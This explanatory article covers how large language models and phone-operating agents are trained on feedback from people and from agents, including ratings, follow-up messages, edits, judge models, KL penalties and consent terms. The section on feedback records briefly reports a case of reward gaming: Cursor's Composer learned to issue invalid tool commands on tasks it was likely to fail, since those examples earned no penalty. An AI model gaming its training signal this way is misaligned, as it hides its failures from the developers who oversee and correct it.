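# Training large language models on feedback from people and mobile agents

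## What global models, mobile agents and feedback are

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions and carry out instructions. When people use the model, they produce evidence of where it does well and badly, such as ratings, rewritten answers and tasks that stopped halfway. Developers can train the model further on that evidence. More and more of this evidence comes from phones, because language models now operate phones as well as chat on them.

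Google's Gemini assistant, for example, can order groceries by tapping through a shopping app on an Android phone. Suppose the phone's owner asks for a carton of milk and the assistant puts two in the cart. Google's help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, lists a wrong quantity as a likely error. The owner, who can watch the assistant work, taps "Take control" and changes the quantity to one. The assistant takes screenshots as it works. If the owner has left the Keep Activity setting on, trained reviewers look at these screenshots and Google uses them to improve its services, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Improving services can include training the generative models on Google's servers. Google does not say whether the owner's correction itself becomes a training example.

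Other developers describe that last step openly. At the phone maker Xiaomi, according to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), annotators rather than the phones' owners replay an agent's failed attempts, find the action that made each one fail, and supply the right action with a reason. The corrected step then goes into the training data. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the correction from the user's next message. If a user writes "you should have checked the file first", a second model gives the previous action a low score and extracts a hint about what to do instead, and the server trains on both. They call whatever follows an action, whether a reply, a tool's output or a changed screen, the next-state signal. They tested the method on simulated users, so we don't yet know how well it would work with real people's remarks.

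The Gemini assistant in this example is a mobile agent, a language-model agent that runs on or operates a mobile device and acts for its user. It leaves a feedback record of the request, what the model did, what followed, and who or what judged it. For the milk, the record would contain the owner's request, the taps that added two cartons, the change to one carton, and the owner as judge.

### Local and global models

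Phones have little memory to spare for training. *Fed MobiLLM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a fairly small model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), takes more than 14.5 gigabytes of memory, even with LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Most mobile devices have 4 to 12 gigabytes available. Running a model takes less memory than training it, because training must also store intermediate results and the optimiser's working numbers, but a phone still cannot run the largest models.

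*When Large Language Model Agents Meet 6G Networks* (Xu, Niyato and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the work between a local model of up to 10 billion parameters on each device and a global model of more than 10 billion on edge servers, which are servers close to the user in the mobile network. Its examples are LLaMA-7B for the device and GPT-3 for the server. The device first downloads its local model from the edge server. The local model then takes in the user's words and the readings of cameras and other sensors, and answers directly when the task is simple. When the task is too hard, the device sends the server an intermediate result that describes what the device has perceived and what the user wants, either as text or as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the content). The device has to keep this message small because wireless bandwidth is limited and the connection is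 unreliable.

The global model has more resources than the local model. The server keeps past interactions in a database as long-term memory, retrieves the relevant ones, and reasons through the task step by step. It returns a general plan, which the local model adapts to its own situation and turns into a reply, a call to other software, or a physical movement.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the arrangement with a car accident. Each vehicle at the scene carries a mobile agent, built on LLaMA models, that describes the surroundings from that vehicle's position. The edge agent, built on GPT-4, combines the descriptions into one picture, writes an accident report and sends the vehicles general plans. The combined picture is more complete than a single car's account because no one vehicle can see the whole scene. Feedback would arise after these steps, since a driver might correct the report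 or a vehicle might be unable to carry out the plan.

The line at 10 billion parameters is a convention, and later systems place the boundary elsewhere or have none. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, describes a phone-operating model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at a time. By total size, it would count as global. In Wang and colleagues' system, the server hosts the model being trained, and the user's device sends it requests and streams the interactions back. In all these designs, developers can train a large model centrally, and people and agents find out on their devices whether its output was good.

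### The proposal to "regularize" global models

In a single sentence on feedback, Xu and colleagues write that feedback from people and mobile agents can be collected as datasets for training with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation, "to regularize global LLMs". They add that users and agents could supply evaluations in real time.

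They did not train a global model on anyone's feedback, so their sentence about feedback is an untested suggestion that needs evidence from elsewhere. Their experiments concern two other parts of the system. The first compared two ready-made perception modules, ImageBind and LanguageBind, on several kinds of sensor data. LanguageBind did better on all four kinds for which they report both, for instance 89.8 against 66.9 on a set of everyday sounds. The second tested model caching, the choice of which models an edge server keeps loaded when its memory cannot hold them all. With 30 types of service and 10 edge agents, their rule, which drops the model whose reasoning steps are least useful, had a lower total cost than two standard rules or sending every request to the cloud. They give no score for the accident reports.

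It also depends on what "regularize" means. Xu and colleagues use the word again a little later, when they describe OpenAI's plan to spend a fifth of its computing resources on "regularizing LLMs to faithfully follow instructions or generate safe outputs". There it means bringing a model's behaviour into line with what people want. It very probably means the same in the sentence about feedback, which is part of the same discussion of aligning agents with human intentions.

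In machine learning, "regularisation" has an older and narrower sense. It means anything in the training that limits how far the model changes or which solutions it can reach. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains why language models need it. A classical reinforcement learner starts from random behaviour and so has no abilities to lose, but a language model starts with many, and training it to maximise a reward without restraint can damage them.

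The two senses conflict, because bringing behaviour into line is a reason to change the model, while regularisation in the technical sense limits the change. A developer who trains hard on a million corrections may well get a model that follows instructions better but has also moved a long way from where it began. The proposal should therefore not be read as saying that feedback data by itself keeps a global model stable. For the most part, the data determines the direction of the change and other parts of the training determine its size, although Lambert reports that training on answers the model itself produced tends to keep the change small.

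### How a model assigns probability to an answer

To say how far a model has moved, one needs a description of its behaviour that can be compared before and after. Probability supplies it. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next; the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each worked out given the request and the tokens already written:

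π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the request, y is the answer, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the answer's tokens. If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the model produces that answer with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. For long answers the product becomes tiny, so software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

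The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over answers or actions given a request. Training on feedback changes these probabilities. Since they add up to one for each request, making one answer more likely makes others less likely.

A phone agent does not finish in one answer. It looks at the screen, acts, looks at the new screen and acts again. The full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task is a trajectory. Xiaomi's system, for instance, stores each trajectory with the task description, the screenshots, the actions, the state of the app and the account, the times, and a code for anything that went wrong. The probability of a trajectory mixes two kinds of factor:

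p(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

In this formula, τ is the trajectory, s₀, s₁ and s₂ are successive states of the phone, and a₀ and a₁ are the agent's actions. The π factors come from the model, and the p factors come from the phone and its apps, which may show a pop-up or require a login regardless of what the agent does. Training the model cannot change the p factors. Small error rates compound over a trajectory. If an agent picks the right action 95% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, it completes ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

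Chat is simpler than phone use because, in the standard setting that Lambert describes, each episode is one request and one answer, and a single score covers the whole answer. When a phone agent fails a ten-step task, training it also requires working out which step caused the failure.

### Three ways of training on feedback

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on examples of good answers or actions by raising the probability of each token in them. A step corrected by one of Xiaomi's annotators can be one of these examples.

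Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses people's preferences to train a reward model that gives answers a numerical score. It then adjusts the policy, the language model being trained, towards answers that score well. A penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Each pair contains two answers to the same request, with one marked as better. DPO raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and it also measures this change against a reference model.

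### KL divergence

The usual measure of the distance between the policy and the reference model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same set of answers, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all the answers y and ln is the natural logarithm. Take P as the model after training and Q as the reference model. For each answer, the formula compares the new probability with the old one as a ratio, takes the logarithm, and weights the result by how often the trained model gives that answer.

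Suppose that a phone agent can respond to "add milk" in only three ways, and that training has made it more inclined to add a single carton:

| Response | Reference model (Q) | After training (P) | P × ln(P / Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one carton | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.2355 |
| Add two cartons | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.0811 |
| Ask how many | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.0693 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0851 |

The KL divergence is about 0.085. Single rows can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If training had gone further and left the probabilities at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the divergence would be about 0.60, seven times as large. The most likely response is the same in all three distributions, so a tester who looked only at the agent's first choice would see no difference. The divergence does reflect that the agent has almost stopped asking how many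 cartons its user wants.

The order of P and Q matters in KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Exchanging them in the first example changes the result from 0.085 to 0.092. If the trained model gives an answer that the reference model would never give, the divergence is infinite.

A real model has too many possible answers to list in a table, so developers estimate the divergence by sampling, as Lambert explains. They let the trained model write an answer, have both models compute the log-probability of its tokens, subtract one result from the other, and average the differences over many answers.

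In RLHF, the training itself uses this estimate, multiplied by a number, β (beta), that the developers choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats β as setting how much reward the policy must gain to justify moving away from the reference model. The higher β is, the larger the gain needed for the same move.

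## Collecting feedback from people

People can judge a model's output with a single keystroke or write out a better answer in full. Developers can collect more feedback when it takes less effort to give, but each piece then usually contains less explanation.

### Accepting or ignoring a suggestion

Accepting a suggestion takes almost no effort because it is part of using the product. The code editor Cursor has a model, Tab, that predicts a programmer's next change and displays it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the change or keeps typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers make fewer decisions than that, since many requests produce no suggestion.

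Cursor converts each decision into a reward. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training discourages suggestions below that point. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while seeing about a fifth fewer.

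When a programmer ignores a code suggestion, the reason is unclear. The suggestion may have been wrong, or it may have appeared after the programmer had decided what to type. Acceptance can mislead too, because people accept code and then delete it. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing heavily on the acceptance rate can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore also counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep.

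Cursor uses a similar check for Composer, an agent that makes larger changes to code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues track whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Most of this feedback currently arrives within an hour. They expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

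### Ratings and reactions

Giving a thumbs up or a heart takes a deliberate tap, and few people do it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart, which users give by holding a finger on a reply and choosing it. The hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use one to end a chat warmly. A model trained on hearts alone would learn little about tasks such as debugging.

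Ratings are somewhat related to whether people come back. Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day reactions with whether they were still active in their second week. When the share of messages given a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For thumbs up, the same difference was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs down, with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and ten percentage points is a very large difference for a reaction that one message in a thousand receives.

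Missing ratings are a harder problem. To train a model that predicts hearts, Han and colleagues labelled every reply without a heart as 0, although many of those replies must have satisfied their readers. They also raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% in a dataset of one million examples. Collecting 100,000 distinct hearts would take about 100 million messages.

### Follow-up messages

Chat users often explain in their next message what was wrong with the last answer. They do this to get what they want, so giving feedback takes them no extra effort. The developer, however, needs people or software to identify which messages contain feedback.

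Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat-1M, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat's makers offered free access to the model in exchange for the logs. The shares convert to the following yield:

| Type of user message | Share | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% | 270,700 |
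| New request | 40.40% | 404,000 |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% | 265,100 |
| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% | 47,700 |
| Praise | 1.25% | 12,500 |

Re-attempts with feedback outnumber praise by about 21 to 1, partly because satisfied people tend to leave without saying so. These re-attempts average 272 characters, compared with 725 for a first request.

After the fifth turn, re-attempts with feedback make up 83.15% of user messages. Much of this is probably a selection effect, since the average conversation has 2.54 turns and the people still writing after five are disproportionately those who haven't yet got what they wanted. A developer who applied the 83% figure to all traffic would overestimate the number of re-attempts with feedback threefold.

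Even 265,100 may be too high, because the category is broad. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world and then asks how its social classes view the practice. They count the second question as a re-attempt with feedback, but it could just as well come from someone who liked the first answer and wanted to know more.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter definition to 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 17% contained negative feedback, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no view. These percentages exclude first requests, so they apply to 729,300 of every million messages, which gives about 124,000 negative messages and 7,300 positive ones. Peng and colleagues also treat a relevant follow-up question as mild approval, so they would probably give the hood question the opposite label from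 Jin and colleagues.

For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. This rate is far higher than either automatic count, but the sample is too small to settle the matter. They also found that people sometimes praise a model for complying with a harmful request, which is one of several kinds of noise that a developer has to filter out. The best estimate from the two large counts is between 124,000 and 265,000 corrections per million messages, depending on what counts as a correction.

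### Comparisons, edits and demonstrations

A choice between two answers takes more work, because the person has to read both and the provider has to generate both. On Chatbot Arena, a public site people visit to compare models, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and ranks them. In an ordinary chatbot, users can compare answers only when the provider shows a second one, so the provider controls how often it collects this feedback.

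The choice shows which answer the person preferred, but not by how much or why. Ranking m answers at once gives m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four gives six. Ranking more answers also becomes tiring, according to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026). The survey's own analysis of one dataset, HelpSteer3, found that simple choices contain most of the information needed to recover people's overall preference, and that scores and written comments add little. This is less surprising given that the analysis was trying to recover a preference. Comments were more useful for explaining why annotators disagreed and how strong a preference was.

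An edit shows which part of the output was wrong and what should replace it. It also suggests that the person found the rest acceptable. Editing usually takes more work than complaining because the person must know the right answer, but some edits are easy. A phone owner can edit an agent's work with a tap, for example by changing two cartons of milk to one. How often edits reach the developer depends on where the output ends up. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, puts code in the programmer's own file, and GitHub lists suggestions that users accept or modify among the data it collects. A chat user is more likely to copy a letter into another program and correct it there, where the chatbot's provider can't see the changes.

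A written demonstration is a complete example of the right answer or series of actions. The model can imitate it directly, but it takes the most effort to produce. Ordinary users seldom have a reason to supply one, because if they have already done a task themselves, they no longer need the model to do it. Developers therefore mostly pay for demonstrations, as Xiaomi does when its annotators supply corrected steps, and the number they get depends on their budget.

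### The premise behind implicit feedback

Accepted suggestions, follow-up messages and edits are implicit feedback, meaning that people produce them while trying to get something done and nobody has asked them for an evaluation. To train on a follow-up message, a developer has to assume something about why the person wrote it. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, write the assumption down:

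E[ R(Yₜ, x₀) − R(Yₜ₋₁, x₀) | message t contains feedback ] > 0

Here x₀ is the original request, Yₜ₋₁ is the answer before the user's message, Yₜ is the answer after it, R is how satisfied this user would be with each answer, and E is the average. In words, people step in to get an answer they expect to like better, and on average they succeed.

The assumption allows for many individual exceptions, and *UPSHIFT* lists several. The model may misunderstand the feedback and give a worse answer. The user may be moving on to the next part of the task, correcting a fact or changing the subject. Goals can shift halfway through, and a late message may add a new requirement. Some people want different things for different tasks. Even a real preference can be a bad target for training, since users may like flattery, unsafe content or more confidence than the facts support.

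Wang and colleagues tested whether a consistent pattern remains once the exceptions average out. They measured the difference between a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) for its first answer and for an answer after feedback, and averaged this difference over a user's conversations. They then added the average to the activations when the model answered new questions from the same user, without changing the model's weights.

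Forty simulated users, built from public LinkedIn profiles, each held 60 conversations with the model. On new topics, the best version raised the smaller of two models from 1364 to 1605 on the Elo scale, which rates competitors by their wins. Under the usual formula, that gap means winning about four comparisons in five. An average taken from a different user helped less, so the method had found something specific to each user. But a language model played the users, and another language model with the same profiles judged the answers. The experiment supports the idea that consistent preferences can be recovered from feedback, but it can't establish that real people's follow-ups are as consistent.

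The method also keeps each person's feedback separate, whereas training a global model pools it. Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 59.8% wanted expert-level answers while 24.1% wanted answers a beginner could follow. About half preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones. A model trained on pooled feedback without information about who is asking will tend towards the majority's preferences.

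Pooling data from more users can also give better results, even when the amount of data stays the same. Peng and colleagues built two datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the one with more users produced the better reward model. Jin and colleagues also got better results with data from 1,268 users than with the same amount of data from ten. A developer with a fixed data budget should probably limit how many records come from any one person.

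### Purchases and corrections on a shopping site

Developers of shopping agents can learn from what people buy as well as what they write. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from Jingyan, the shopping agent of the Chinese retailer JD.com. Its method, LOFA, trains an eight-billion-parameter model in two stages.

The first stage uses 7,001 sessions that ended in a purchase. The model ranks the available products, and its reward depends on the rank of the purchased product. When there is one such product, at rank r, the reward is 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and about 0.29 for tenth. The reward is 0 if the product is outside the top ten and −1 if the answer is badly formatted.

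In the second stage, another language model reads what the user wrote after each recommendation and assigns it to one of five categories:

- Explicit criticism (673 examples): the agent broke a requirement that the user had already stated.
- Implicit deduction (5,413): the user adds a requirement that the agent could have worked out from the profile, the conversation or common sense.
- Pure negative feedback (1,987): the user rejects the recommendation without saying what would be better.
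- Comparative preference (176): the user reveals a preference by comparing products.
- Topic shift or abandonment: the user changes the subject or gives up. The researchers discard these messages.

The researchers then run the shopping model in two roles, student and teacher. The student receives only the information the agent had at the time, while the teacher also receives the user's later message, its category and a short explanation of what went wrong. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes the probability of each token given the extra information, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's token probabilities. Over many examples, the student learns to answer more as it would if it had received the complaint in advance.

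| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Purchased product in top ten | Complaint resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 61.0% | about 54.5% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| Corrections only | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then corrections | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

Feedback from purchases accounted for nearly all of the gain in ranking, and feedback from messages accounted for most of the smaller gain in resolving complaints. The ranking result is more solid because purchases are recorded facts. However, the test used old logs, and shoppers could only buy what the old agent or the shop showed them.

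A language model judged whether each complaint was resolved, and one of Zhang and colleagues' examples gives reason for caution about its judgments. A shopper asks for outfits that can arrive today. The original agent recommends several that will arrive tomorrow, and the shopper leaves without replying, which the system records as pure negative feedback. The retrained agent recommends outfits from two of the same brands, this time promising express delivery. The language model marks the complaint as resolved, although nothing in the example confirms that the clothes could have arrived that day.

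### What a feedback record needs

A correction is of little use to a developer who can't reconstruct what the person was correcting. For the milk order, a usable record would contain at least the following:

| Field | Example | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release that operated the phone | A newer version may no longer make the mistake |
| Full context | The request, earlier messages, the screens and the agent's taps | "One, not two" means nothing without them |
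| Alternatives shown | Other milk products and pack sizes on the screen | A choice is evidence only relative to the options |
| Feedback and its source | The owner changed the quantity to one | An owner, an annotator and a judge model differ in reliability |
| Time | When the agent acted and when the owner stepped in | Prices, apps and people's wishes change |
| Consent | The account type and privacy settings at that moment | They determine whether training may use the record |

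The model version matters most for reinforcement learning. Cursor's method for training Tab needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so every update makes earlier suggestions out of date. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data from it.

How much context to keep depends on the product. Han and colleagues store up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the reply and whether the reply received a heart. The shopping records also need the user's profile and the search results. In one record, the agent had 56 products to choose from for a birthday gift. Without that list, the record would not show which products the shopper passed over.

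Developers should keep records of failed actions too. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

### Consent and providers' terms

In 2026, providers could usually train on individuals' conversations unless they opted out, and usually did not train on business customers' data unless they opted in. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* applies the first rule to ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and the second to ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. Opting out applies to new conversations. Codex has a separate control for training on a user's full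 working environment.

Under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub also began training on data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users on 24 April unless they opted out. Business and Enterprise users were unaffected, and people who had already refused data collection for product improvement remained opted out. GitHub may train on private code that Copilot processes while the user is working, but not on private code that is only stored.

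If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training taps thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user rates its Claude models, according to a late-2025 version of its privacy page. A one-tap rating can therefore give the company far more text than the user may have had in mind, and a record needs to show whether permission came from the general training setting or from the rating.

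OpenAI deletes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user clears it, unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already removed the details that link it to the account. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. According to its page, Anthropic also does not train on "incognito" chats, even for users who have turned training on.

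These defaults also affect whose feedback a global model learns from. Conversations on business accounts are not used for training unless the organisation agrees, so a developer who relies on the defaults will see many more corrections from personal accounts than from business ones. Developers can fill part of this gap by collecting feedback from their own staff. Before the April change, GitHub had trained on data from Microsoft employees, and it reports that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages.

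## Collecting feedback from agents

An agent leaves evidence about its work even when the user says nothing. Taps change the screen, commands return output, and each attempt at a task ends in a state that a program or a model can inspect. Developers can run agents on practice tasks continuously without users, so they can collect far more of this feedback than corrections from people. The quality of the feedback depends on how developers turn the evidence into a score.

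### Next states, program checks and judge models

The term "agent feedback" covers three different things. Suppose an agent has to put one carton of milk in a shopping cart, and it taps "Add":

- The next-state signal is what follows the tap, such as a screen on which the cart now holds one item. It is an observation and contains no score.
- A program check is a piece of code that inspects the result. It could read the shop's database and return "success" if the cart holds exactly one carton of the right milk.
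- A judge model's opinion is the verdict of another model, which receives the task, the agent's actions and some screenshots.

Some next states, such as a failed software test or an error message, are fairly clear evidence that something went wrong. A new screen is harder to interpret, since an agent can reach an order page that looks normal but lists the wrong product.

Program checks are the most dependable source of feedback on the facts they cover, but someone has to write them, and they need access to the app's data. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ClawGUI* that this favours emulators, programs that imitate a phone, because the developer fully controls an emulator's operating system and can let a check read an app's database. On ordinary phones, which do not allow this, their open-source training system relies on a judge model.

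Programs can still check what appears on a physical phone's screen. For its own test tasks, Xiaomi's system searches the structured description of each screen's buttons and labels, and reads any remaining text from the screenshot. To confirm a train search, for example, a rule checks that the departure is Beijing, the arrival is Shanghai and the date is "Tomorrow". According to the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, experts wrote and refined such rules for 100 tasks. Xiaomi relied mainly on annotators and judge models for the roughly 120,000 attempts in its first stage of training.

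*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tension between reliability and scale that is leading developers to combine several kinds of check.

### AI feedback since Constitutional AI

Training with judge models grew out of work on chatbots. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a short list of principles. The model criticised its own answers to harmful requests and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. These choices replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied labels for helpfulness. The researchers trained a preference model on both and used its scores for reinforcement learning. They called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

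Later work found that AI labels could be about as useful as human ones, at least for some tasks. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one summarising model on AI preferences and another on human preferences. People preferred their summaries to the starting model's 71% and 73% of the time, respectively, a difference too small to show that either model was better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. But it also found that judge models can favour the answer that comes first, or a longer answer even when it is no better.

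A judge of agents has an advantage over those early judges because it also receives evidence of what happened after the action. *MAI-UI Technical Report*, by Alibaba's Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes a judge that gives screenshots priority over the agent's own account of what it did. Xiaomi found that a judge becomes unreliable when it assesses a long attempt as a whole, because the evidence for each part gets lost in the rest. Its judge therefore splits a task into parts, such as opening a shop, searching, choosing an item and adding it to the cart, and accepts the attempt only if the agent completed every part.

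### Votes and hints from the next state

OpenClaw-RL, which Wang and colleagues released in March 2026, trains a model on a server while people use it. Every request from a user's device carries a session identifier, so the server can keep different users' conversations apart. The agent's main replies and the results of its tools become training data. The server also answers background requests, such as those for organising the agent's memory, but does not turn them into training examples.

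The next request from a device contains the reaction to the previous action, either a user's message or a tool's output. A judge model on a separate server reads the action and the reaction, and votes +1, 0 or −1. It is instructed to vote +1 if the user says thanks or moves on, or if a tool returns a result without an error. It should vote −1 if the user asks for a change or repeats the request, or if the action causes an error, and 0 if the reaction is ambiguous. The system can also take the majority of several votes, and it used three votes per action for an agent that operates a screen.

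The judge has to treat every request for a change as negative. This catches many real complaints, but it also penalises good work when a user has simply thought of something to add. The same ambiguity caused the very different counts of feedback in WildChat.

The judge also decides whether the reaction contains information that would have improved the action, since a vote alone doesn't provide this information. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences. For the milk order, this might be "Add one carton unless the user gives a quantity." The system appends the hint to the original request and computes the model's token probabilities again. As with JD.com's shopping agent, the same model acts as the teacher when given the extra information and as the student otherwise.

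Suppose that the model was about to write the quantity. Without the hint, it gave "two" a probability of 0.55 and "one" a probability of 0.40. With the hint, these become 0.05 and 0.90. The differences in log-probability are

"two": ln(0.05 / 0.55) ≈ −2.40

"one": ln(0.90 / 0.40) ≈ 0.81

Training therefore makes "two" less likely and "one" more likely at this position, whereas a vote applies to the whole reply. In the experiments with personal agents, the system capped each difference at 1 in either direction, so −2.40 would become −1. Without a cap, a few extreme differences can dominate an update. The system also considers only the model's four most likely tokens at each position and gives more weight to the more likely ones.

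Poor hints can pull the model towards text it would never have written, which makes training unstable. The judge therefore writes several hints, normally three, and the system picks the one that changes the model's list of likely tokens the least. This choice matters a great deal, as the results below show.

### How quickly OpenClaw-RL learned preferences

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three users simulated by a language model. A student wanted homework solutions without bold text, numbered lists and other marks of AI writing. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens. A teacher wanted comments with warm phrases such as "well done!" The tasks were school mathematics problems, and the first message in a session never mentioned the preference. The researchers counted a preference as learned once the model's first reply satisfied it in three sessions in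 a row.

They compared the system with Mem0 and Cognee, which leave the model unchanged and instead store information about a user to add to later requests. The table gives the average number of sessions needed, over the three users and five trials:

| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
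| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints alone were slow, probably because many reactions contain no correction and so produce no hint. Adding hints to votes saved about four sessions on the shared model. With a larger model, hints helped only when the system selected them carefully. Votes with well-chosen hints took about 12.5 sessions, compared with 15.8 for votes alone and 16.1 for votes with randomly chosen hints.

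When each user had a separate model, training did no better on average than storing notes, and for the student it did worse, at 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0. Storing notes also avoids the computation needed for training, although it makes every later request longer. The argument for training depends on the shared model, where each user seems to have benefited from the others' feedback. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the three preferences were related. All three users wanted fuller and more conversational answers than the model usually gave. Users with opposite preferences might slow each other down.

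These preferences were also unusually easy to learn. A few lines of code could check most of them, and the simulated users followed fixed instructions that specified their preferences. The figure of 10.3 sessions therefore applies to preferences that are clear, stable and compatible.

Wang and colleagues also trained agents that use command lines, screens, software projects and tools. For two of these, they compared using only a score for the final outcome with adding the judge's assessment of each step. Adding the step assessments raised the result from 0.19 to 0.25 for the tool-using agent, which they tested on new mathematics problems, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for the screen-operating agent, which used desktop software. They evaluated the screen-operating agent on the tasks it had trained on, so its small gain is no evidence that it would do better on unfamiliar tasks.

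### Practice on emulated phones

Phone agents need many attempts to learn from. Emulators are convenient for this because a developer can run hundreds at once and reset each to the same starting point. Alibaba trained its MAI-UI family of phone agents in software environments like these and on recorded screens, and its report gives test results from the same kinds of sources.

Zhou and colleagues begin with tasks from app manuals, experts and public datasets. A language model creates variations by changing details such as dates and prices, or by replacing objects. Human annotators carry out some of the tasks on an emulator, and several existing agents attempt others. A second annotator checks the human attempts, and a judge model checks the agents'. When an agent fails, the judge finds the longest run of correct actions before the first mistake, so the team can keep that part. The team then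 trains its model, has the new version attempt more tasks, and repeats the process.

Some tasks deliberately leave out information. For example, the agent might have to email a file to a colleague without knowing the address. It can ask for it, and a language model that has the missing details replies as the user. These exchanges become part of the trajectory, so the agent practices asking before it acts.

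The next stage is reinforcement learning on emulators, up to 512 of which can run at once on ten servers. The developers assembled more than 35 apps, including open-source stand-ins for commercial ones, such as Mall4Uni for a shopping app. Since they host these apps themselves, they can set up each task exactly and read the result from the app's data. Programs score the tasks that have a clear end state, and a judge model scores those whose checks would take too much work to write. This stage raised the eight-billion-parameter model's score on AndroidWorld, a test of 116 tasks on emulated phones, from 64.7% to 70.7%.

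Tang and colleagues trained the smallest MAI-UI model further on 64 emulators. When they scored only the outcome of each attempt, the model completed 17 of 117 test tasks (14.5%). When they added a judge's score for every step and changed the training method to use it, the model completed 20 (17.1%). Chance could easily explain this difference. Their system can also train on physical phones, but these results come from emulators.

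### Passing a task from phone to server

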